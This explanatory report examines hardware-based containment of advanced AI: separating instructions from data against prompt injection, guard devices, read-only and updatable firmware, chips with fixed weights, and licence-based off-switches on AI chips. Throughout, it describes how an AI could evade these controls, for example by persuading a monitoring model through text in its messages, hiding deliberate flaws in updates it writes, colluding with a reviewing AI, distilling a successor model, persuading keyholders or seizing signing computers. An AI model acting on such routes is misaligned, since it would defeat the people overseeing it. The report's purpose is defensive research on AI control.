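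The researchers tested this on six models with 7 to 13 billion weights, after training them on ordinary tasks with no examples of attacks. Separation scores rose by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, and the models stayed about as useful as before. The average success rate of prompt injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of tests, which hid commands in ordinary text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The change on the second set varied widely between models. The rate for Mistral 7B dropped from 33.4% to 9.6%, while the rate for Llama 2 7B hardly changed.

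The models had all the information they needed to avoid the remaining failures. A simple classifier could tell instructions from data with 100% accuracy using the numbers in the first layer of one ASIDE model. When the researchers gave the planted questions the embeddings of instructions, the model answered them almost twice as often, so the marking had an effect. But the network had only learned to take the marking into account, and sometimes it didn't, whereas a processor with non-executable memory has a circuit that blocks data from running, whatever the data contains.

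Similarly, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), labels and warnings in a prompt are useful but "do not create a hard security boundary".

### A proof that perfect separation is impossible

Pant and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of training could guarantee security in models of the usual design. They define a secure model as one whose decisions about permissions, such as whether to use a tool or refuse a request, can depend on what an untrusted text means but never on how it is encoded. Adding a meaningless string of characters to a harmful request should never make such a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Researchers have found strings that do this to several existing models.

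One step in their argument concerns how well anything could work out where a piece of text came from by looking at the model's internal numbers. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − *d*),

where *d* measures how different the numbers are for the two kinds of text. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. Suppose some internal signal is high for 90% of trusted text and for 20% of untrusted text. Then *d* is 0.7, and the best possible guess is wrong 15% of the time. No cleverer way of reading that signal would help.

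In an ordinary model, the embeddings of instructions and data certainly overlap, because words such as "the" and "help" appear in both and have the same embedding in each. Deeper in the network, Pant and colleagues have to assume the overlap. ASIDE also shows that designers can remove the overlap in the embeddings. The proof is therefore less general than it first appears, and it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model would fail. Its other main point is harder to answer, because training can cover only finitely many phrasings of a request and an attacker can keep inventing new ones.

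The proof does not apply to designs that enforce the separation from outside the shared network. One such design handles trusted and untrusted text in separate networks that interact only in limited ways. Another leaves decisions about tools and permissions to a separate program, a kind of guard that the language model cannot override.

Even perfect separation of this sort would do little to contain a superintelligence. It would protect the AI's owner from commands that outsiders hide in emails and web pages. But if training had given the AI harmful aims, those aims would be in the weights, and the AI wouldn't need a command to pursue them.

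The research matters more for AIs that monitor other AIs. Suppose a guard uses a language model to decide whether the main AI's messages look dangerous. Those messages are the monitor's data, and the main AI could include text in them that persuades the monitor to approve them. Putting the monitor on a Harvard processor would not prevent this.

### What separation does for a guard device

A guard device benefits most from separation when its data can't amount to a program, which is easier to achieve when its task is narrow. A guard that accepts only 16-bit messages and stores nothing between messages has 65,536 possible inputs, and engineers could test them all. With one-kilobyte messages there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible inputs, so engineers would have to prove that the guard is safe or test only a tiny sample.

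By this standard, the guards that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose differ a great deal. The one for executable files has to read files of any length, but it does the same arithmetic on every byte and never has to interpret the contents, so separate memories would protect this simple program well.

The network guard has a harder job because it relies on declared formats, which work like the table that controlled the door. If an AI could get a misleading declaration accepted, the guard would follow it correctly and let the wrong data through. A guard that has to parse many complicated formats also contains much more code, which gives an attacker more errors to find and more code fragments to reuse.

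Even the simplest guard would have weaknesses that separation can't remove:

- Its program might contain an error that makes code reuse possible, as the voting machine's did.
- Its program might do exactly what its designers specified, while the specification overlooks a harmful case.
- Its list of approved hashes is data that someone might change.
- The chip might not behave as the design assumes, as RowHammer shows.

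Formal verification addresses the first weakness well, since a proof that the program had no memory errors would have ruled out the one in the AVC Advantage. Verification would also help a guard on an ordinary processor, so some of the safety that people attribute to the Harvard architecture comes from having a program small enough to verify. The architecture is then a second layer of protection in case the proof rests on a mistaken assumption.

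### How to find out

Separating instructions from data on the AI's own processor clearly leaves the network's behaviour open to change, but nobody has measured how much it would slow an AI trying to improve itself. To measure this, researchers could give the same AI agent a set of programming tasks on two systems, one with locked executable memory and no outside computer to run code on, and compare how far it got on each.

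The best evidence about guard devices would come from building one and inviting people to break it. The guard would need a formally verified program, a verified processor design with separate memories, and a precise rule, such as "never pass a file whose hash is not on the list". Independent attackers would receive the complete design and several finished chips. They could send the guard any data they liked and would win if the guard ever broke the rule.

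Testing a second guard that runs the same program on an ordinary processor would show how much the separate memories contribute. The organisers could plant the same errors in both copies of the program and count how many the attackers used to gain full control of each device. If the numbers were similar, designers would do better to spend their effort on verification and control-flow integrity than on a Harvard processor.

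A successful attack would prove that the design can be defeated, but a failed one would be weaker evidence that it is secure, especially against an attacker more capable than any who had taken part. The AVC Advantage might well have survived such a contest in the 1980s, before anyone had published the technique later used to defeat it.

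## Can read-only memory be updated without giving the AI a way in?

The programming error that let researchers take over the AVC Advantage was in its ROM, so correcting it would have meant replacing chips in every machine. The designers of a guard device could avoid this by making its program updatable, but the AI might then be able to use the update path too.

### Four kinds of read-only memory

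Who can change the contents of a read-only memory, and how easily, depends on its type.

| Memory | Who can change it | How | Cost of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask ROM | The chip factory | The contents are part of the chip's physical layout, so the factory has to make a new chip | Weeks or months, plus new production stencils (masks) |
| One-time programmable memory | Anyone with a blank chip and a programming device | The device permanently blows tiny fuses in the chip | A new chip and a visit to the machine |
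| Ultraviolet-erasable memory | Anyone who can remove the chip | Ultraviolet light through a window in the casing erases everything, and a programming device writes the new contents | A visit and perhaps half an hour |
| Flash with a write-protect line | Whoever controls the line, using software that can reach the chip | Electrical signals rewrite the chip where it sits | Seconds, plus a visit if the line has a hand-operated switch |

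Someone with access to one-time programmable memory could still change it after it has been written, but only by blowing more fuses. Nobody can repair a blown fuse, so if intact fuses stand for 1, that person could turn 1011 into 1001 but never into 1111.

Flash is by far the most convenient of the four, but its protection depends on details that are easy to get wrong. The chip ignores write commands while a wire called the write-protect line carries a certain voltage. If a person sets the voltage with a switch, software cannot change it, but if another chip on the board sets it, an AI that took over that chip could turn writing back on. On many flash chips, the line protects only the settings that determine which regions are locked, so a board with a working switch can still leave its firmware writable if those settings are wrong.

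Requiring someone to visit the machine controls when the memory changes, but not what is written to it. A technician who erases a chip with ultraviolet light still gets the new contents from a computer. If the AI has altered the file on that computer, the technician will install the AI's version.

### An AI that runs only from ROM

In one detailed proposal, posted in an online forum discussion, technicians would load the AI's code into read-only memory (ROM) with an external debugger, a tool that plugs directly into a chip. Nothing inside the machine could write to that ROM, and a circuit that enforces access rules would raise an error if the AI tried to read it. The processor could still fetch instructions from the ROM, so the AI could run its code but not change or study it.

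The machine would have working memory but no permanent storage that the AI could use. Its operators would give it a problem and the data they thought relevant, take the answer, and reset the machine, which would erase everything else the AI had worked out. They could inspect the machine's working memory through the debugger connection, so they wouldn't have to rely on the AI's account of what it was doing. They might also run the chip very slowly to give themselves time to react.

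This would stop the AI from leaving notes for itself between tasks. Some information would probably still get through, because operators who liked an answer might include it in the data for the next problem.

By its author's account, the proposal depends on the assumption that an AGI could not run on general-purpose hardware. If so, governments could control the necessary chips as strictly as they control missile parts. Today's largest models need specialised accelerators, but companies sell those in enormous numbers, and a single accelerator can run many different models.

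An AI doesn't have to change its own code to produce a more capable AI. Commenters in another forum discussion point out that it could write a new one from scratch, with the same goals, and run it on other hardware. Keeping the AI from reading its own code would not prevent this. Developers already train small models on the answers of larger ones, so an AI that knew nothing about its own weights could still pass on much of what it can do by answering many questions. It would need a way to send those answers out and a computer to train the new model on. ROM therefore only helps against self-improvement if other safeguards restrict the AI's network access.

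Learning is another difficulty. Training a neural network means changing its weights repeatedly, so the weights must be writable on some machine. ROM can protect the AI only after training, and if training has given the AI harmful aims, ROM will preserve those too. An AI that runs from ROM also can't carry what it learns from one task to the next, so its owners would be tempted to give it some writable memory. One commenter compares fixed code to a controlling device that scientists have implanted in an extremely intelligent person's brain. The person might gradually grow tissue that does the device's job, and then remove the device. Similarly, an AI with enough writable memory might come to depend less and less on its fixed code.

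The people who approve changes then become the AI's target. Persuading them may be easier than persuading a keyholder to release the AI, because releasing it breaks a rule, while approving updates is part of their job. The AI would only need a plausible reason why the new version is better. Competition would add to the pressure, since a company whose rivals improve their software every week will not want to wait for a technician to install each update with a debugger.

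### A guarded update, step by step

Suppose engineers find a flaw in version 6 of a guard device's program and want to install version 7. The device keeps the program in flash, with a hand-operated switch on the write-protect line. A careful update would go like this:

1. **An engineer writes the change.** Everyone else has to trust the engineer and the engineer's tools. The compiler, which turns readable source code into machine instructions, could add something that appears nowhere in the source.
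2. **Other engineers review it.** They have to trust their own understanding of the code and the computers on which they read it. To check the compiler, two teams can compile the same source on unconnected computers with different compilers, use each result to rebuild the original compiler, and compare the outcomes.
3. **A keyholder signs the new program.** The private key stays on a computer with no network connection, which produces a signature that fits only this file. The keyholder has to trust that the file is the one the reviewers approved, and can check by comparing its hash with a hash that the reviewers wrote down on paper.
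4. **The device checks the file.** It computes the file's hash and uses a public key to confirm that the signature matches. The checking program and the public key should be in memory that no update can change, such as mask ROM. If the checking program contains an error, the device may accept a forgery, and the only cure is a new chip.
5. **The device checks the version number.** Version 6 has a valid signature too, so an attacker who wanted the old flaw back could simply send the old file. The device therefore keeps a counter, often a row of one-time fuses, and rejects any file with a lower number. Its owners have to trust that the counter can't go down. If version 7 turns out to be worse, they can reissue the old program as version 8.
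6. **A technician turns the switch.** The flash now accepts new contents from *any* software that can reach it, so the technician has to trust whatever is running on the device at that moment. It would be safest to disconnect the device from the AI first. Afterwards, the technician can turn the switch back and use a separate instrument to confirm that the memory contains the approved file.

To install its own program under this procedure, an AI would need to steal the private key, forge a signature or find an error in the checking program, and would still have to wait for somebody to turn the switch.

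However, the last four steps give almost no protection against a harmful change that the reviewers have approved, because the signature is genuine, the version number is higher, and the technician turns the switch as instructed. Something similar happened at the software company SolarWinds. Attackers got into the systems that assembled its products, and in 2020 the company signed and distributed updates containing the attackers' code, which thousands of customers installed.

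### When an AI helps to write the update

The first step used to involve only human authors. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers its code in general, so it doesn't show that Claude writes firmware for anything that guards it. But a company that works this way would have to make an exception to keep the AI out of the update path.

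An AI that writes many changes also has many chances to hide something in them. Suppose it hides a flaw in ten changes over a year, and reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each one. The chance that they catch all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so at least one flaw gets through about 65% of the time. The reviewers would almost certainly catch some of the others, and if they recognised even one as deliberate, they could stop trusting the author. They might not recognise it, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an ordinary mistake.

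Designers can avoid most of this problem for a guard device by having people write and verify its short program. The inference program that runs the AI is harder to protect this way because engineers constantly adjust it to save time and money. Having people write all of it would be expensive, and if an AI wrote it, a second AI reviewing the code might miss the same flaws or even collude with the first.

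### Attacks that go around the checks

An attacker may also be able to bypass the checks and use the machinery that writes the memory. Francillon and Castelluccia (2008), in *Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices*, demonstrated this on the Micaz, a small wireless sensor with a Harvard processor. Many people believed at the time that nobody could inject code into such a device. Francillon and Castelluccia write that a true Harvard architecture would prevent anyone from changing the program remotely. But manufacturers rarely build one, because owners would have to collect all their sensors to correct a mistake. The Micaz had a bootloader, a small built-in program that could copy new software into the instruction memory.

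Francillon and Castelluccia used code reuse to make the sensor run parts of its own bootloader, which let them install a program of their choice by radio. The program remained after the sensor restarted. They also built a version of about one kilobyte that could spread from one sensor to the next.

Signed updates would not have prevented this. The researchers assumed that any official remote-update system checked where the software came from, but their attack didn't use that system. They needed to know the sensor's existing program in advance, and they relied on a memory error that they had put into a demonstration application. They considered several defences, such as clearing the data memory at every restart, and found that all had limits.

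Keeping the program small would not have been enough either. An automated search found code fragments suitable for one stage of the attack in nine of ten sample applications. The smallest of the nine was 2.2 kilobytes, and the tenth, called Null, was 0.6 kilobytes. A short program is safer mainly because its designers can find and remove the memory errors, rather than because it leaves an attacker nothing to reuse.

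The sensor's attackers could install new instructions because the sensor was able to rewrite its own instruction memory. The AVC Advantage voting machine couldn't rewrite its ROM, so its attackers could only reuse the instructions already there in a different order. A hand-operated switch on the sensor's memory would have blocked the permanent installation, because even the bootloader couldn't have written anything while the switch was off. Such a switch would be impractical for hundreds of sensors scattered across a landscape, but practical for a guard device in a data centre, where staff can easily reach it.

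Attackers have also changed firmware outside the laboratory. In 2018 the security company ESET described LoJax, malicious software that a hacking group had installed in the flash chip that holds a computer's firmware. It could survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard drive. The attackers' tool worked on computers whose write protection was missing, wrongly configured or vulnerable to a known flaw. LoJax is therefore evidence that people often fail to use the available protection properly, but it is little evidence of how well a correctly wired switch would resist attack.

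The main American guidance on the problem is *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It recommends mechanisms to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and recover from attacks quickly and securely. According to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by the firmware company AMI, the guidance covers graphics processors, network controllers and storage devices as well as the firmware that starts the computer.

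Recovery adds a risk, because restoring firmware from a backup is a second way to change it. The backup needs the same protection as the original, including the check on version numbers. Otherwise, an attacker could damage the current firmware to make the device restore an older version. The guidance addresses *unauthorised* changes, but an AI wouldn't need to make one if people approved a change it had written.

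### Weights built into the chip

Write-protecting the program still leaves the weights writable, and they matter more for what the AI does. Several groups of chip designers have recently put the weights into ROM or wiring as well, though for speed and efficiency, not to contain a superintelligence. An ordinary accelerator has to fetch the weights from memory repeatedly, which takes more time and energy than much of the arithmetic.

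Size is the main obstacle. A model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each needs

8 billion × 4 bits = 32 billion bits = 4 gigabytes,

which is a great deal to fit on one chip next to the circuits that do the calculations. Designers therefore store each weight less precisely. At 2 bits per weight, the same model needs only 2 gigabytes.

In *ROMA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a chip for phones, cars and robots that could hold such a model entirely in ROM. They expect the main model to need replacing only every few years. The Canadian company Taalas has manufactured a chip, the HC1, with a version of Llama 3.1 built in. Its co-founder Bajic reports 17,000 tokens per second for each user in *The path to ubiquitous AI*. The German technology site heise online reached almost 16,000 when it tried the public demonstration. Its article, *AI inference cast in silicon*, gives about 230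 for Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator, running the same model.

| | ROMA | Taalas HC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the chip | 3 billion weights at 4 bits, or 8 billion at 2 bits | 8 billion weights, at a mixture of 3 and 6 bits |
| Still writable | Adapters and working context | Adapters and working context |
| Chip area | 504 mm² | 815 mm² |
| Power | 33 watts | About 200 watts for the whole card |
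| Tokens per second | Up to 31,800 | About 17,000 |
| Basis of the figures | Simulation of a circuit design | A working chip, mostly measured by its maker |

Bajic acknowledges that the HC1's answers are somewhat worse because of the low precision, and the model was already old when the chip appeared. Taalas executives told The Next Platform (*Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, 2026) that the next generation would hold about 20 billion weights per chip. The 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 would need 21 of those chips, compared with 51 chips like the HC1. In August, the chip maker AMD (2026) announced that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the technology with its own graphics processors.

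An AI running on an HC1 cannot rewrite the chip's fixed weights. To change the model, Taalas alters two of the chip's metal layers, and it says it can turn a new model into working hardware in two months. Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* points out that this works only for chips still in the factory. The owner of a chip already in use has to buy a new one. An update therefore passes through the developers' weight files, the software that turns them into a chip layout, the factory and the person who swaps the cards. An AI could still interfere with the weight files before production, but it could do so from the chip it was running on only if the machine holding that chip was connected to the developers' systems.

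Building the weights into the chip can also save a lot of circuitry. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) estimates that making the weights programmable would require 6.8 to 11 times as much logic in its design, plus memory to store them. That design uses superconducting circuits, so the ratio may be very different for ordinary chips. Still, companies are much more likely to adopt a safeguard that makes a product cheaper than one that makes it more expensive.

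### What stays writable on these chips

The adapters are a serious gap. An adapter is a small set of additional weights that adjusts a model for a particular task, and the chip adds its effect to that of the fixed weights. Take the tiny network that released a file only if two supervisors approved, because both of its weights were 0.6 and the total had to exceed 1. Suppose that those weights are now in ROM, and somebody loads an adapter with the values 0.6 and −0.6. The sums are

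0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

The first supervisor can now release the file alone, although nobody has touched the ROM.

Real adapters are small compared with the models they adjust. A typical adapter for a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, almost 17 million in all, might contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This limits how much new knowledge an adapter can add, but a small adapter may still be enough to change how a model uses the knowledge it has. *BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) also combines weights in ROM with adapters, so the gap isn't limited to one company. To contain an AI, designers would have to leave the adapters out or protect them with the same signatures and switch as the guard's program.

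The working context has to stay writable in any case. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a clean division, in which the chip with the weights stores nothing between steps and an ordinary processor manages the context. A guard could then inspect or erase everything changeable in one place. But the processor would still need its own protection, since it runs software and exchanges data with the outside world.

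Li also estimates that wiring the weights into the chip would raise the cost of copying them from about $2,000 to more than $50,000, because a thief would need specialised equipment to examine the chip. He acknowledges that side channels could still leak information. The estimate concerns human thieves, but the design would also make it harder for an AI to send a copy of itself elsewhere, because the machine would have no file of weights to send. The developers would still have the file the factory used to make the chip.

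The speed of these chips makes them harder for people to supervise. The forum proposal would have run the AI slowly so that its supervisors could keep up. At 17,000 tokens per second, a model produces very roughly 13,000 English words each second, which would take a person about 50 minutes to read.

### What would settle the question

A test could come close to showing whether an AI can write to protected memory while a hand-operated switch is off. Engineers would build guard devices, each with its checking program in mask ROM and the rest in flash. They would give attackers, including the most capable AI agents available, complete control of the main computer connected to each device. The attackers would win by changing a single bit of the flash. On half of the devices the switch would stay off throughout, while the other half would receive ordinary updates during the contest. If the attackers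 won only against the devices that received updates, the weakness would be in the update path, and designers could reduce it by updating less often or disconnecting the device before each update.

A separate experiment should test how well reviewers catch harmful updates, because a circuit can't distinguish them from good ones. An AI would write realistic updates to a short guard program and a full inference program, with a known number of flaws hidden in each set. Reviewers would then examine the updates under normal working conditions. If they caught nearly every flaw in the guard program, that would be good evidence for using updatable memory in guard devices. If they missed many flaws in the inference program, write-protecting it would achieve little, since an AI could wait and hide its changes in the next release.

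Researchers could measure how large an adapter must be to undo a model's safety training. If it must be nearly as large as the model, a chip with fixed weights and little adapter memory would be fairly safe. If a few thousand numbers are enough, the adapter memory would need as much protection as the weights.

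## Off-switches built into AI chips

Read-only memory can also hold a public key that an AI chip uses to check whether it has permission to run. A chip with such an off-switch needs a steady supply of operating licences and stops when they run out. An ordinary kill-switch depends on a stop signal, such as the worldwide broadcast that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy propose, so an AI could keep running by blocking the signal. Cutting a licensed chip off from the outside world would instead shut down the AI running on it, because no new licences could arrive.

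The idea got attention in Washington in January 2024 through *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It proposes "on-chip governance", the use of security features on AI chips to manage national security risks while protecting users' privacy. Export controls strict enough to work on their own would harm American companies and push other countries towards chips made without those companies, so the report recommends on-chip governance as a more precise tool for governments.

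Aarne, Fist and Withers warn in their report that existing mechanisms need hardening before anyone relies on them against a determined attacker. They want the Commerce Department to encourage this work through advance market commitments, which are promises, made before a product exists, to buy it if it meets a set standard.

### How a security block works

James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* puts thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout each chip. Every block checks licences independently:

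1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part of the chip's work.
2. The block generates a random number. The chip collects the numbers from all its blocks and sends them to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authority approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for each number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring, and checks that the licence is for the number it generated. If so, it adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
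5. The allowance falls by one with every operation the block performs. At zero, the block stops working until it gets another licence.

The block's own work has to be simple but essential. The block might be a switch that sends data left if the first digit of an address is 0 and right if it is 1, or part of the circuit that adds numbers. In binary, 5 is 101 and 7 is 111, and adding them requires carrying digits from one column to the next. If the block that handles the carrying stopped working, the chip would add 5 and 7 and get 2 instead of 12.

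The random number prevents a replay attack, in which somebody records a valid licence and uses it again. For example, a block might generate 5,817 on Monday and receive a licence for that number. If it generates 2,304 on Tuesday, Monday's licence will not work, even though its signature is still genuine.

Real blocks would use numbers with 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, using two licences a day for five years, would leave about 3.65 × 10¹³ old licences for an attacker to collect. The chance that a block's next number matches one of them is

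(3.65 × 10¹³) ÷ (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻²⁵.

This calculation holds only if the numbers are random. If an attacker could make the random-number circuit repeat its output, one old licence would work indefinitely. Petrie therefore suggests combining several sources of randomness, and building some blocks that use a counter made of one-time fuses instead of random numbers.

### Why thousands of blocks

Computer security usually favours the attacker, who needs only one weakness, while the defender has to cover them all. Petrie wants to reverse this by putting several security blocks on each chip. An attacker with the chip in a laboratory might bypass one block, but the rest would still stop the chip.

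If an attacker could alter a block without damaging the chip 99.9% of the time, the chance of altering 10,000 blocks safely would be

0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. At ten minutes per block, the work would take 69 days for each chip. The design aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and unlocking that many would take about 1,900 years of machine time. An attacker who found a way to send work around a few dead blocks would not need to alter them all, but would still need to bypass most of them.

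These calculations assume that the attacker has to defeat the blocks one at a time. Like layers of containment, blocks that share a design can all fail for the same reason. A mistake in the licence-checking circuit would be present in all 10,000 blocks, and anyone who found it could use it to defeat them all.

Petrie considers seven kinds of attack on the chip, and none of the defences is complete.

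| Attack | Petrie's defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing an old licence | A new random number for every request | The random-number circuit might repeat itself |
| Running programs that avoid the blocks | Several blocks on every route that data can take | An audit of the chip's layout might miss a route |
| Disturbing the chip with voltage changes or lasers, so that a check goes wrong | Randomly timed checks, and detectors that reset the allowance | One disturbance might affect many blocks at once |
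| Editing the circuits with a beam of ions | Placing security circuits so close to essential ones that an edit risks breaking the chip | Editing tools may become more precise |
| Extracting a secret from the chip | Storing only a public key, so that there is no secret to extract | Blocks of other designs do store secrets |
| Adding a backdoor during design or manufacture | Auditing the design and taking sample chips apart | The altered chips might not be in the sample |
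| Breaking the cryptography | Using several algorithms, including some that should resist quantum computers | A new mathematical method might break more than one |

Petrie would mix different kinds of block on the same chip so that they don't all share a flaw. One kind uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret binary digits, which the authority also knows, and each licence must supply the 50 digits that the block requests. After a hundred licences, an eavesdropper would know up to half of the secret, and so about 25 of the next 50 digits. Guessing the other 25 could take 2²⁵ attempts, or about a year at one attempt per second. That estimate assumes the block requests the same digits after each wrong answer. If it requested a new set each time, an attacker would sometimes get a set with fewer unknown digits, and the expected time would fall to about three weeks.

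### What it would cost, and what exists so far

A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which Petrie converts to roughly 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. Designing and testing the chip would probably cost more than the extra transistors, since the blocks would sit in the middle of its calculations and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work.

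Petrie reports neither a prototype nor a simulation. Two projects from 2026 have tested related ideas.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate built between an ordinary processor and an AI accelerator on the same chip. The processor normally starts a job by writing 12 settings, including where the weights are, where to put the result, and the command to start. The gate requires a separate circuit board to approve the whole list first. The board encrypts the list together with a sequence number, and the gate holds back every setting until it has checked them all, then marks the approval as used. In tests with a language model running on the accelerator, the gate let through all 21,000 jobs that the board had approved and blocked all 14,700 that had been changed or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds to each job, or roughly two milliseconds to the 210 jobs in one pass through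 the model.

This is good evidence that a fixed circuit can enforce permissions against hostile software, and El-Hadedy also proved mathematically that the gate's release mechanism works for all inputs. But the proof and the tests exclude physical attacks, which are Petrie's main concern, and the gate relies on a secret key. The gate also checks the address of the weights but not their contents, so it would still approve the job if someone replaced them with another set at the same address.

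*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, adds a switch to the circuit designs of two small graphics processors. The switch disables or slows the processor when it detects an authenticated 64-byte message from an outside monitor. In testing, it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. It would take up less than a millionth of a graphics chip.

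Unlike Petrie's blocks, this switch leaves the chip running until a message arrives. Forzani tried to hide the message in ordinary-looking sentences, which the AI would unknowingly decode as it processed them. Statistical analysis could detect these sentences, so a capable AI might learn to recognise and avoid them. A licence avoids this problem because the chip stops when no message arrives.

### How quickly the chips would stop

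A licensing authority can't stop a chip until its current licence runs out. If licences last 24 hours and expire at evenly spread times, refusing to renew them would stop the chips after 12 hours on average and 24 hours at most. Shorter licences would stop the chips sooner but need more frequent renewal.

| Length of licence | Average time to stop | Longest time to stop | Renewals per second for a million chips | Signatures per second with 10,000 blocks per chip |
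|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 36 hours | 72 hours | 4 | About 39,000 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 12 | About 116,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 278 | About 2.8 million |

The last column matters because every block needs a licence for its own random number. A modest data centre could do the calculations, but many machines would have to use the private key constantly, so it couldn't stay offline as the key for firmware updates can.

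Short licences also make breakdowns more dangerous. With one-hour licences, a one-hour failure at the authority would stop every chip. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery methods such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Owners worried about a failure might renew early and build up a reserve of licences, which would keep their chips running longer if the authority refused to issue more.

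The times in the table apply only to chips working at full speed, because Petrie's allowance is measured in operations, not hours. A 24-hour licence would last two days on a chip running at half speed. Counting operations still has an advantage over timing the licence with a clock, because an attacker who slowed the chip's clock to extend the licence would slow the AI by the same amount.

### Stopping an AI as well as an owner

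Petrie designed the blocks to stop people who have the chip in their possession, such as a secret project with a billion dollars to spend. An AI running on the chip has no ion beam to alter the blocks with, and the blocks are fixed circuits with no code to rewrite. The AI could try to find calculations that avoid the blocks, or use the server's power settings to disturb them. Otherwise the defender would be in a strong position, much as with a simple guard device.

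A licence permits a chip to run without specifying what it may run. An AI that broke into a company's data centre could use the company's licensed chips, and the company would keep renewing the licences until somebody noticed the AI. The authority might then have to cut off the whole company, because a random number doesn't identify the chip that generated it. Petrie mentions licences for particular weights or tasks as future work, and El-Hadedy's gate is a step in this direction.

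The reversed default does help against persuasion. If three keyholders have to sign every licence, an AI that wants to keep running has to persuade all three, rather than just the one it would need to block a joint shutdown. In the earlier example, with a 10% chance of persuading each keyholder, its chance of staying on falls from 27.1% to 0.1%.

In practice, nobody would read and sign 12 requests a second. The authority's computers would approve them automatically until somebody intervened, so the chip would keep running by default even though it is designed to stop without approval. An AI would benefit from any confusion or delay among the people who could intervene, and it might take over the signing computers.

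### The signing key and the people who hold it

A thief with the private key could issue unlimited licences. Petrie would keep it in tamper-resistant hardware and divide control of it among several parties. Replacing a stolen key would be very difficult, because the matching public key is part of the wiring of every chip already sold. Those chips would keep accepting the thief's licences for as long as they worked. Using different keys for different batches would limit the damage. If a million chips were divided among 100 keys, a thief with one key could license only 10,000 chips, but the design is meant to prevent unauthorised use even on that scale.

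Destroying the keys would be just as serious, because no chip could ever get another licence. Backups in several places protect against this, but each backup gives thieves another target.

The authority would also have enormous power over anyone who depends on AI. A 2024 news report reposted on Slashdot describes a similar proposal by researchers, in which regulators would renew the licences and chip makers would administer them. The researchers warned that a badly implemented switch could become a target for criminals. A criminal who took control of the authority could threaten to stop a country's chips unless the country paid a ransom.

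Governments could use the same threat. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips contained location tracking and a remote shutdown, according to a statement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied the claims. If the United States controlled a real off-switch, other countries would have good reason to avoid American chips.

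Sharing control between countries would make the system more acceptable, but it requires a rule for how many of them must sign each licence. Any one country could shut down the others' chips if all had to sign, or keep a dangerous AI running if one signature were enough. Requiring three signatures out of five avoids both problems, because it takes three countries to keep the chips on or to shut them off. Countries that expect to be outvoted might still refuse to join.

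### Chips already in use

Petrie's blocks cannot be added to a chip after manufacture. New chips take years to design and even longer to replace old ones. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the combined computing power of all Nvidia chips was doubling every ten months. If that rate continued and every new chip had an off-switch, older chips would provide half of the total after ten months and about 6% after 40 months. But the older chips could still do as much work as before, so an AI that could run on them today could run on them then.

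An earlier proposal by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), would add licensing to existing chips through a firmware update. The chip must verify its firmware, refuse older versions, and have some secure permanent memory. These features are fairly common, and public documents suggest that the H100 has all three. Petrie thought such chips could support licensing within a year.

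The firmware version is much less secure, because an attacker might need to defeat only one mechanism. Owners would also have to install it, and those with something to hide would be the least willing. It could still help in data centres whose owners cooperate, and a government could make the update a condition of sale for new chips of an existing design.

### The dispute with chip makers

Nvidia rejects the idea of building off-switches into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, responded to the Chinese accusations with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He argues that a kill-switch would be "a gift to hackers" and a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar. He compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

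The statement also recalls the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and its existence damaged users' trust.

Some of these objections apply to Petrie's design more than others. A hacker who defeats one security block gains nothing, so the chip has no single point of failure that would let someone run it without permission. The design can also be public, unlike a secret backdoor, and it doesn't give the authority access to anyone's data. But Nvidia is right about the danger of stopping chips that ought to run. The chip's thousands of security blocks don't prevent this, because they all depend on the same authority. A hospital would need long-lasting licences or chips without the circuit.

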